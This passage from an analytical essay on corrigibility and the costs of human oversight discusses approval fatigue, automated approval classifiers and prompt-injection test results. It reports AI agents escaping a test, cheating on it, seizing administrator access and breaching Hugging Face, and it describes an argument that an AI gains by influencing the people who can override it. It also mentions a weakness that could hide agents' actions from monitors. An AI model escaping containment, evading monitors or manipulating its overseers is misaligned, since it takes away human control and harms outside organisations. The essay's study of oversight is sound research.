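The owner can reduce these costs, because the agent follows her instructions. She could tell it to sign any contract worth less than $5,000 without looking for a reversible alternative. This makes the agent's caution much easier to adjust than a fixed rule, but an owner under pressure from rivals may keep raising the limit.

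Harms's way of training the agent could also be slow. The developers first train a model on examples of corrigible behaviour, keeping it slow and small enough that researchers can clearly out-think it. They give it increasingly unfamiliar tasks, look for cases where it stops being corrigible, and add those cases to its training. The model has no contact with the internet during this work. The developers make it more intelligent only when everyone is very confident in it, and they halt or partly reverse the process whenever they find an anomaly.

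A team that followed this plan would give up some of what Hubinger calls training competitiveness. If it had a six-month lead and the testing took seven months, a less careful rival would overtake it. Harms answers that corrigibility is a much simpler target than human values, and that a nearly corrigible agent would help its developers fix the remaining faults. This is a good reason to prefer corrigibility to trying to give the AI human values, but it doesn't help much against a rival that attempts neither.

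### Helpers that people can also stop

An agent may delegate work to copies of itself or to other programs it builds or hires. Soares and colleagues require these to obey shutdown commands too, which leaves the agent fewer designs to choose from.

A simple calculation suggests when this would matter. Suppose the quality of each available design is a random number between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely. The best of n designs then has an average quality of

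100 × n/(n + 1)

Suppose each design's quality score is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100. The best of ten designs then scores 91 on average. If half of them can't accept correction, the best of the remaining five scores 83 on average. With 100 designs, ruling out half lowers the best design's average score only from 99 to 98. The restriction therefore reduces quality only slightly when there are many good designs, provided that quality is unrelated to accepting correction. It could reduce quality far more if the best designs were usually the ones that people can't correct, such as programs that rewrite themselves too quickly for anyone to keep up.

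Hudson's *Simplifying Corrigibility* argues for dropping this requirement from the definition of corrigibility. Hudson groups building an AI that nobody can stop with other catastrophes a corrigible AI could cause, such as starting a nuclear war or redirecting an asteroid towards the Earth. All are failures of safe exploration, which means trying things out without causing irreversible damage. Hudson would deal with them by making the agent's goal favour outcomes that change little and that people can easily reverse.

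Hudson thinks this would leave a simpler problem. Designers can rank outcomes by how easy they are to reverse, but ranking outcomes doesn't straightforwardly remove an agent's resistance to shutdown. Corrigibility researchers could then concentrate on that resistance while others worked on safe exploration.

The agent might also regain the use of some helpers. It could use a program with no off switch to sort photographs, because the program couldn't do much damage. But a general preference for reversible outcomes would discourage the agent from signing the two-year contract. Hudson's approach could therefore relax the limit on helpers while making the agent more cautious about everything else, so its overall competitive disadvantage might grow or shrink.

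Nobody had a ready method for this kind of safe exploration when Hudson wrote the essay. In the discussion below it, a reader asked how anyone could tell from the state of the universe in 100 years whether an AI had manipulated somebody in 2032. Helpers present a similar difficulty, because until somebody tries to stop a helper, the world may look the same whether or not it would accept shutdown. Hudson's later transformation doesn't rely only on a general preference for reversible outcomes, because it also discourages an agent from deliberately modifying itself.

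Christiano gives a reason to think that correctable successors could help a developer compete. As developers combine AI systems into more powerful ones, the values of the combined system may gradually drift. Christiano expects a corrigible system to keep trying to correct that drift, unless the drift is large enough to destroy its corrigibility. A developer who gave up correctable successors would have more designs to choose from but might lose control of the result, and the AI could then win the competition without its developer gaining anything.

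### When each side fears that the other will act first

Rivalry between AIs can also change how they behave towards their own principals. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, extend the off-switch game to several agents. In their main example, two nations have AI systems that detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. Each system can act at once, wait for human approval or shut itself off, and must choose without knowing what the other will do. Each cell lists the first system's payoff, then the second's.

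| | Second system acts | Second system waits | Second system shuts off |
|---|---|---|---|
| First system acts | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| First system waits | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| First system shuts off | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If the second system is off, the first does best by waiting and gets a payoff of 5. If both are running, the best outcome is for both to wait, because the two nations can then coordinate their response. But a system that expects the other to act gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one in which both wait and one in which both act.

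With these payoffs, a system does better by acting only if the other system is more than two-thirds likely to act. If the other system acts with probability p and otherwise waits, acting is worth 3p + 4(1 − p) and waiting is worth 2p + 6(1 − p). Agrawal and colleagues classify the pair as incorrigible because there is an outcome in which both act, but this doesn't mean that the systems would usually act.

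"Corrigible" in this game means willing to wait for approval, so the result applies directly to action-level deference. An agent under goal-level deference could still accept an order to stop, but it would act at once, so its nation would not fall behind by waiting. Even so, each nation could end up with a payoff of 3 when it might have had 6.

Their leaders might then want to correct their systems, but the same payoffs could make them hesitate. (This assumes that an action takes long enough to interrupt, which the game leaves out.) A nation that shuts its system off while the other's is still acting gets 0. If it tells its system to hold back, it gets 2, which is still less than 3. Both nations would gain if they held back together. Goal-level deference therefore lets a nation keep up with its rival, but the rivalry discourages it from making the corrections that this deference is supposed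 to allow.

An agreement to hold back could work in this game, even though the leaders can override their systems. Neither side would gain by breaking it, because waiting together is worth 6 and acting while the other waits is worth 4. If acting while the other waits were worth 7, each side would do better to act, whatever the other did, and each would need a promise that the other's leaders couldn't cancel. That brings back the commitment problem, and there may be no court to enforce a contract.

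Agents may stop waiting even when they aren't rivals. In their more general analysis, Agrawal and colleagues give all the agents the same actual payoff but let their beliefs about it differ. They prove that if the values of two actions add up, agents that would wait when alone also wait when together. This can fail if the actions affect each other.

In one example, an agent acting alone waits for a fallible human only if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5, so it waits when it expects a value of 0.4. Suppose there is a second agent, and the two agents' actions are worth 0.15 more together than separately. If the first agent expects the second to act, its own action adds 0.55, so it acts without waiting.

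Agrawal and colleagues suggest that designers could reward agents for waiting, or arrange the agents' work so that the combined value of their actions is roughly the sum of the separate values. The second idea might suit two agents that handle separate parts of the shop, but a nation that doesn't control its opponent's system can't use it. The model leaves out repeated play and communication, either of which might help the agents coordinate on waiting.

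### What the power to override costs the agent

These costs fall on the people who use the AI, but an agent may also see the power to override it as an obstacle to its own goal. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) analyses an agent that is sure its goal is right and that it is pursuing the goal well. Such an agent expects to achieve less if it can be overridden, even before anyone overrides it. The shop's owner may therefore rarely correct her agent, yet her power to do so can still give it a constant incentive to avoid correction.

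Clark argues that caring about people doesn't remove this incentive. An agent that values human welfare has a strong reason not to kill anyone, but it may still gain by influencing the few people who can override it or by making itself indispensable. Suppose an AI serves 10,000 people and five managers can override it. Winning over those managers could harm only 0.05% of the people whose welfare it values. In Clark's model, the harm outweighs the gain only if the share of people who can override the AI is at least as large as the share of its goal that it would recover. If it would recover 1% of its goal, at least 100 people would need to be able to override it.

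The calculation assumes, among other things, that the harm is limited to the managers, that welfare can be summed across people, and that the agent sees no chance that an override would correct a mistake. Clark accepts that researchers disagree about how many AI systems have such settled goals, and that an agent uncertain of its goal may prefer to defer. An agent that expects being overseen to be useful has a reason to preserve that oversight, however few people hold the override. The argument also would not apply to Christiano's agent, because its goal already includes satisfying its overseer's wish to be able to correct it.

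A company can also become dependent on its agent without the agent intending it. After a year, the shop may have no employee who knows how to place an order by hand, because the owner saved money by not training anyone. Her competitors are tempted to do the same. A shutdown that would once have cost her an hour's sales might now cost a week's, so she would be less willing to stop the agent, though she would still have the right to. Clark describes the extreme case as an override that still exists formally but that nobody can use in practice.

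### Which kind of deference operators would give up first

Operators would probably give up action-level deference first. An operator who approves every action spends time on this in every job, and usually finds that the action was harmless. The approval gate is also easy to remove, because it is a setting in the harness. Goal-level deference burdens her very little on a job that needs no correction, and to get rid of it she might have to retrain the model or buy a different one. She also has a selfish reason to keep it, since it lets her change her mind.

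That reason is weaker when someone else can correct the AI. If a regulator or the model's developer can change the agent's goals, the shop's owner may see only the risk that they will interrupt profitable work. She might keep her own power over the agent and try to remove theirs.

A rare cost can still be large. Suppose one job in 1,000 comes with a $50,000 deal, but only if the owner gives up her power to correct the agent. If she always refuses, she loses an average of $50 per job, not much less than the $75 it would cost her to approve every action. But she is tempted every day to turn off the approval gate, and only occasionally offered a deal for giving up correction.

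This makes goal-level deference more stable, but not permanent. If there is a 1% chance on each job that the owner turns off the gate, there is a 63% chance that she turns it off within 100 jobs. If she would accept one in ten of the offers to give up correction, the chance that she gives it up on each job is 0.01%, which adds up to 1% within 100 jobs and 63% within 10,000.

However, while she can go back to approving each action after a bad week, she can't count on regaining control of an agent that refuses correction, so one bad decision may lose that control for good. The offers may also be most tempting in wars and races, where the stakes are highest and a partner or an opponent demands an irrevocable commitment.

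Competition can reduce goal-level deference even if most owners refuse every offer. If 1,000 shops each run 100 jobs, about ten will have given up correction by the end. If those ten grow faster than the others, uncorrectable agents will handle a growing share of the work. Something similar could happen in training if developers build each new model on the best-selling previous one. A model that abandoned a nearly finished task whenever its user seemed to object might sell worse than one that carried on, so developers could unintentionally select against the willingness to stop.

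Governments could forbid owners to give up the power to correct an agent's goals. This would burden businesses less than requiring human approval for every consequential action, but it would be harder to enforce. An inspector could check the shop's logs to see whether the approval gate was on. To find out whether the agent would still accept a new goal, someone would have to try to give it one, and an agent that accepted the change in a harmless test might not do so when more was at stake.

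## What approving each action costs in practice

Coding agents are one way to test whether operators stop approving each action before they give up the power to correct an agent. These agents edit a program's files and run commands on a developer's computer, and developers have used them widely both with and without approving each action. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally asked for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Users could turn these requests off, and could interrupt the agent while it worked.

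### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) uses two kinds of data. The first is Claude Code sessions, which let the researchers follow a user's work from start to finish, though nearly all of it is programming. The second is a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models. This sample covers more kinds of work, but the researchers could only see one action at a time. They couldn't read the underlying conversations because of privacy rules, so they had Claude classify them.

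Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to more than 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops, and the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

People who trusted the agent more also interrupted it more. Anthropic explains this as a change in how they supervise. People who approve every command rarely need to interrupt because they can refuse a bad one, but once they turn approval off, they have to step in when the work goes wrong.

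This is a shift from action-level deference towards the kind of control that goal-level deference is meant to preserve. However, it doesn't show that Claude would accept correction, because the harness can halt a model whether or not it cooperates. Most interruptions also left the goal unchanged. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Only 5% were to change the requirements partway through.

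Experience may not have caused all of the change either. People who reach 750 sessions presumably like the product and may have been more willing to trust it from the start. They may also take on harder tasks, which need more input. Since users had to approve every action manually by default, some of the rise in auto-approval may come from people finding the setting.

The sample of tool calls fits the same pattern. A person was involved in some way in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. One of Anthropic's explanations is that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. This is to be expected, since each approval adds waiting time.

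Claude also stopped work to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. So users who had stopped approving actions could still have to answer questions.

### Approval fatigue

People who must approve many requests, nearly all of them harmless, tend to stop paying attention. Anthropic's engineering post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives this approval fatigue as a reason for looking for an alternative, and reports that users accepted 93% of requests. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, reports 97%.

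People can approve most requests and still be reviewing them carefully. If 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfectly attentive person will approve 97 of them. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, which is more informative. They may have rejected many of those plans because they wanted something different, rather than because they saw a danger. But that still suggests people have more to contribute when deciding what an agent should do than when deciding whether it should run a particular command.

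Anthropic also reports a more direct test, in which a research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks in a test environment without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

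This greatly weakens the case for approving everything. Approving all 600 of the shop's actions was worth the $75 it cost only because the owner always caught a rare, expensive mistake. If she caught it 13.6% of the time, her approvals would save $13.60 on average instead of $100. If the mistake could happen only in ten large payments, approving just those would cost $1.25 and still be worthwhile, unless the delay was expensive. She might also read ten requests more carefully than 600.

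The testers may have been less careful than real owners, since the code wasn't theirs and they had nothing to lose if it broke. But many real users had already arranged not to receive requests. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands through automatically. 62% of users had at some point either bypassed permissions or told Claude not to ask again about shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permissions bypassed. These users gave up action-level deference individually, mostly by changing a setting, as the critics of deference expected.

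### Letting a second AI decide

Auto mode is a form of automated approval, in which a second AI system decides whether an action may go ahead. According to the engineering post, it works roughly as follows:

1. Claude can read and search files without a check. It can also edit files inside the project, where the user can review the changes and undo them.
2. Most other actions, including shell commands and requests to websites, go to a classifier. This is a model that first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking.
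3. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier reasons about it at more length and makes the final decision.
4. If it blocks the action, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision back to a person.

The classifier receives the user's requests and the actions Claude is trying to take, but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to get an action approved. It also doesn't receive the contents of web pages or files, where an attacker might have hidden instructions. A separate check scans that material and warns Claude about anything suspicious.

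In one case that auto mode is meant to block, a user asked Claude to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work on a program). Claude found branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer, and the deletion would have been hard to undo.

An agent in auto mode rarely waits for a person, so it avoids most of the delay of action-level deference. Auto mode's safety depends on how good the classifier is. In the engineering post's tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff. At that rate, it would block two or three harmless actions in a 600-action job, and Claude could usually continue after each block by trying another approach.

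It also missed 17% of the cases in which Claude had really tried to do something dangerous that the user hadn't authorised. There were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

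Few people seem to do that. When the classifier judged the same commands as the 1,053 testers, it blocked 89.0% of them, including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers caught only six that it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. In that experiment, adding a person would have caused a delay and provided almost no extra protection.

The commands in the experiment were clearly dangerous to anyone who read them, which favoured the classifier. A person should have more of an advantage when the danger depends on something only they know, such as the shop owner's promise to her old supplier.

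Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is harder to interpret. It covered only sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, and a model graded the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But these rates don't measure how common such harm was across all sessions. If the safety systems flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often, serious harm would have been more common in auto mode overall. Users also chose their own mode, and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

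OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automated approval mode of its own, called Auto-review. Anthropic paid an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test both products with 72 scenarios in which hidden instructions tried to make the agent do something harmful. The company ran each scenario ten times. These are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Agent | With automated approval | With no approval |
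|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest Claude models | 0% | 0.09% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.83% | 19.03% |

The Codex figures are better evidence for automated approval than the Claude figures, because automated approval prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Codex. The Claude models resisted nearly all the attacks without help, so auto mode had few left to stop. Anthropic notes that OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review, which could change the results. The test involved no human reviewers, so we can't tell from it whether either system is better than a person.

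Developers can improve a classifier more easily than they can improve a tired reviewer. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, spent two weeks looking for attacks that auto mode would miss. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several of its plans. On October 22, it announced it would do the same in most of its Claude apps the following week, extending automated approval well beyond programming. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

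### What the extra pull requests measure

Anthropic says that in organisations on its Team and Enterprise plans that adopted auto mode, the people who use it ship about 25% more pull requests. A pull request is a set of changes a developer proposes to add to a shared program, and a colleague usually reviews the changes before they are added.

Taken at face value, the figure means that each pull request takes about 20% less time in auto mode. That is a competitive advantage, but it is much smaller than the sevenfold slowdown in the shop. One reason is that producing a pull request involves much besides answering permission requests, such as deciding what to build and reading the result. Another is that many users in manual mode had already exempted some commands from approval. A company that required a person to approve every action might lose considerably more than 20%.

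The benefit could also be smaller than it looks, because the people who adopted auto mode may have been more productive anyway. Anthropic doesn't say whether it compared them with other users or with their own earlier output. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) studied 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. Before the early adopters of AI tools started using them, they were already producing nearly two standard deviations more pull requests than their colleagues.

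He and colleagues therefore compared each developer's output before and after adoption. The average increase was between 14% and 42%, depending on the statistical method, and the lowest estimates weren't clearly different from zero. Adopting AI tools at all is a much bigger change than turning off approvals, so a 25% gain from auto mode alone would be surprisingly large.

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more useful work, since developers can raise the count by splitting one change into several. He and colleagues found no sign of this at their company, where the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, but they couldn't measure whether the extra code was useful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the figure because it sells the product. In *enabling independent research*, it acknowledges that the analyses AI companies publish often address the companies' own questions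 instead of those outside researchers would ask.

### When human review becomes the limit

People may review an agent's finished work even when nobody approves its commands. Adobe, for example, runs Claude in auto mode to build web pages, and engineers review the resulting pull requests. One approval then covers hundreds of actions, so the agent waits far less often. But if agents produce enough pull requests, reviewers can't keep up.

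At the company that He and colleagues studied, the chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached the target after ten months. By then, the total number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of people reviewing them had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level.

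The share of pull requests that humans reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI systems reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The table applies these percentages to every 100 pull requests the company had at the start, so its figures are approximate.

| | At the start | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
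| Reviewed by a person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed by a person who left a comment | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |

People reviewed more work than before, but mostly by approving it without comment. The median reviewer left comments on about three pull requests a month throughout. This supports the premise that people don't speed up as AI improves, at least when they review work closely enough to comment on it.

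The figures also suggest roughly how much keeping the old standard would have reduced output. If the company had still required a person to review 89% of pull requests, and its reviewers could have done no more than they did, it could have handled about 237 pull requests instead of 310. If it had required comments at the old rate, it could have handled only about 167, and a rival without such a rule could have produced nearly twice as much. The company could have hired more reviewers, but that would also have cost money.

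Careful review also became slower. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests that received comments took more than about 63 hours from first change to completion. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 hours in 2026. The company's overall delays fell mainly because more of its work skipped careful review.

The company didn't obviously suffer for it. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes fell slightly, and developers didn't do a disproportionate amount of bug fixing after submitting AI-written code. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that these measures would miss outages and code that is hard to maintain. The company could also undo most bad changes, and skipping human review would have been much riskier if it couldn't.

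Weaker evidence from elsewhere points the same way. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, a company that sells software for measuring engineering work. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, and their review times rose by 91%. In the survey and interviews for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), some developers suggested that they began using AI for review because the number of pull requests was growing.

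Evidence from public code is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI. That gap disappeared once the researchers adjusted for who was contributing. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate was only about 50% before such agents were in use, and it later fell below 30%. Developers who use the most automation may therefore always have worked with the least review.

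### Stopping for permission and stopping for help

An agent may pause to ask a person for permission or for help. It asks for permission when it could carry on but isn't allowed to. It asks for help when it lacks something it needs to do the job well, such as a fact or a decision about what the user wants. A rival that deferred to nobody would avoid the pauses for permission but still need much of the help, so not every pause results from deference.

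Anthropic's February study gives the most common reasons why Claude stopped of its own accord:

| Reason for stopping | Share | Kind of stop |
|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | Help |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | Help |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | Help |
| To get missing passwords or access | 12% | Either |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | Permission |

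The last column is an interpretation, and a bolder agent could have picked an approach without asking. Still, requests for help outnumbered requests for permission by about six to one. The figures exclude permission requests that the harness imposed, so they don't show how much of their total time users spent on approvals.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often people intervened when the company's own researchers used coding agents. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI describes these interventions as steering that the agents needed to succeed. If so, a competitor couldn't have avoided them by removing an approval gate.

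When an agent also needs human help, the delay from approvals can be easy to miss. In an invented example, a job takes 100 minutes of an agent's time, 30 minutes of human help and 10 minutes of approvals. The approvals make the job about 8% longer, 140 minutes instead of 130. If the agent becomes ten times faster, they make it 25% longer, 50 minutes instead of 40. If the agent then stops needing help, they double the job's length from 10 minutes to 20.

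Agents seem to need less help than they did. The November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that agents completed 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 13% in March, and 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación sin ayuda humana* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks its researchers delegated.

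The need for help also varies widely within AI research. Agents succeeded on their own in 79% of tasks monitoring a training run, but only 25% of tasks writing code for the systems that run finished models. Approval gates would probably be a noticeable handicap in monitoring well before they mattered much in the harder coding work.

Researchers can reduce the waiting by running several agents at once. According to Infobae, two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers ran four or more simultaneously at their busiest times.

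### How far the evidence from coding extends

Programming is unusually well suited to letting an agent work and correcting it afterwards. Developers can test code before anyone uses it, compare versions and restore an old one if something breaks. Anthropic points out that in law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work can take as much expertise as doing it, so people may be slower to give up approvals there. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

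At a software company that He and colleagues studied, developers who adopted AI produced about 44% more pull requests in projects started since 2022. In older projects, the increase was about 12% and wasn't statistically significant.

The coding evidence may also make action-level deference look more tiresome than it has to be. Claude Code originally asked by default for approval of many commands and edits that a user could easily undo, whereas action-level deference requires approval only for consequential actions. In Anthropic's sample of tool calls, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible. An agent that asked about only those would make about five requests in 600 actions. If each request took a minute, they would add 5% to a 100-minute job, or 50% if a faster agent did the same job in 10 minutes. However, some reversible actions are still hard to undo, and Claude classified each call separately,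 so the true share of consequential actions is probably higher.

Other kinds of work involve many more actions that affect outsiders or can't be undone. When the shop's agent switches suppliers, nearly everything it does affects someone outside the business, and it can't take back a customer's address once it has sent it. Approvals would delay this kind of work more than they delay programming, but people would also have more reason to want them.

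These studies show that many developers stop approving actions when they have the choice, and that the approvals they do give may catch few dangerous commands. The studies don't show that companies lost business by approving each action, because none compares companies that kept doing so with otherwise similar ones that stopped.

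## Whether correction arrives in time when nobody checks each action

A developer who turns off approvals can still interrupt a coding agent, but only after noticing that something has gone wrong. Noticing is easiest when the developer started the job and is watching the screen. But companies also run large numbers of agents that nobody watches. If people learn of a mistake only after the agent has finished, being able to correct it is much less useful.

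### Four steps from mistake to repair

A correction takes four steps, and a faster AI affects each one differently.

| Step | Main cost | Effect of a faster AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the mistake | Computing for automated monitors, or a person's attention | Monitors can keep pace, but people can't |
| Decide whether to intervene | A person's time, and work lost to false alarms | The agent does more during the same delay |
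| Stop the agent | Building a stop mechanism that reaches every agent | Software can stop an agent in seconds |
| Repair the damage | Redone work, and losses nobody can undo | There are more wrong actions to repair |

The agent may keep working during the first three steps. Suppose that noticing takes time N, deciding takes D and stopping takes S, and that the agent spends a time a on each action. Between the mistake and the stop, it takes

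(N + D + S)/a

further actions. If all of them are useless, the agent has wasted N + D + S of its time, however fast it is. But the number of wrong actions rises with its speed. If the shop's agent picks the wrong supplier, an agent that is ten times faster will send that supplier ten times as many customers' addresses before the owner can stop it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in a research environment that was meant to be closed. The agents got out while looking for the answers to the test. This timeline follows OpenAI's technical report.

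| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent exchanging messages with other agents, and cases of forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert leads staff to the test, and they decide that it can continue |
| July 5 | Staff find that agents have taken over a shared service, and take it offline |
| July 7 | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again |
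| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| July 19 | Another alert leads OpenAI to stop the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents carried out the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses this |

OpenAI took more than eight days to notice that its models had attacked Hugging Face. By then Hugging Face had caught and contained the attack without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The alert on July 19 came after agents in later tests started attacking OpenAI's own systems, and staff discovered the link to Hugging Face while investigating those attacks. Without them, OpenAI might have taken even longer to notice.

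Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. By June 27, two weeks before the breach, staff had traced the suspicious activity to the test and found that the agents were using a shared service to exchange messages. They could have stopped the test but chose not to, and a faster alarm would not have changed that decision.

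Stopping the agents was also slow. The alert on July 19 came at 12:03, and staff began to stop the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, including passwords for security tools. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents needed less time than that, under four hours, to develop a way of cheating that worked on the whole test. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work using the family of models mainly responsible, but on July 29 it had to shut down one more version.

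Repairing the damage took much more than switching off the agents. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created and rebuilt much of the affected system. On July 19, agents running on a different model regained administrator access using material that earlier agents had left behind, so stopping the earlier agents without removing that material would not have been enough. Hugging Face had to replace its stolen passwords. Once an agent has copied private data to a public site, nobody can be sure of getting it back.

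Each delay mattered partly because the agents acted quickly. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), they carried out tens of thousands of actions over a weekend, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Those events average about six a minute, or nearly 2,000 in five and a half hours.

### Other breaches in 2026

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). The earliest tests took place in April, at least three months before the disclosure.

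OpenAI responded much faster in September. During training, one of its models used a configuration error to contact an outside chatbot. According to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room*, an automated monitor detected the contact, and OpenAI paused its most advanced training the same day.

| Incident | Act | Developer's discovery | Developer's disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | Tests from April onwards | By July 30 | July 30 |
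| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 19–20 | July 21 |
| OpenAI model contacts an outside chatbot | September 20 | September 20 | Late September |

The improvement from eight days to less than one is encouraging, but it covers only the cases that somebody noticed. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI reviewed its models' past activity after July, and by October had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* mentions a hacked Australian government website among the cases that companies admitted after July, and a lawsuit in which California counts 80 incidents of "loss of control" at OpenAI. METR, which evaluates AI models, has documented dozens more across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. The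 typical delay may be longer than the famous cases suggest, because the delay is still growing for any breach that nobody has discovered.

### Earlier alarms and a faster stop

OpenAI has since changed the first three steps. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes automated monitors that continuously check a model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more powerful systems. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. After the most serious alerts, staff have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and if they can't, the company expects them to pause the work. Pausing is therefore now the default after a serious alert, whereas on June 27 the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

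In November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that makes stopping a research job faster. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) explains that each job has an identification number, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. Once a person or a monitor orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds, whether or not the agent cooperates. But if Control Room fails, every job has to wait, so OpenAI accepts the risk of halting its own research.

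The next table applies these delays to the shop's 600-action job. The last column allows 30 minutes for the alert, 30 minutes for the decision and 35 seconds for the stop.

| AI time per action | Length of the whole job | Actions before a stop after 35 seconds | Actions before a stop after 60 min 35 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 1 h 40 min | 3 | 363 |
| 1 second | 10 min | 35 | All 600 |
| 0.1 seconds | 1 min | 350 | All 600 |

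The two faster agents finish the job long before anyone decides to stop them. The owner can still have the agent change the suppliers back, but she can't prevent the original changes. A 35-second stop is therefore useful only if a monitor can trigger it without waiting for a person. OpenAI's system allows that, but then the monitor's false alarms also stop work.

False alarms delay a fast AI proportionally more than a slow one. Suppose each job takes 600 actions, and one job in 100 sets off a false alarm that halts it for an hour while a person investigates. That adds an average of 36 seconds to each job. The job takes 0.6% longer if each action takes 10 seconds, 6% longer if each takes one second, and 60% longer if each takes a tenth of a second.

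OpenAI claims that its present monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, even an hour of deliberation would have left plenty of time. But it is easier to design a monitor for a known attack than for a new one. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported a weakness that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to the Straits Times. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. The September incident is better evidence that the monitors work, since OpenAI had not chosen it as a test.

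### Agents that went beyond their limits

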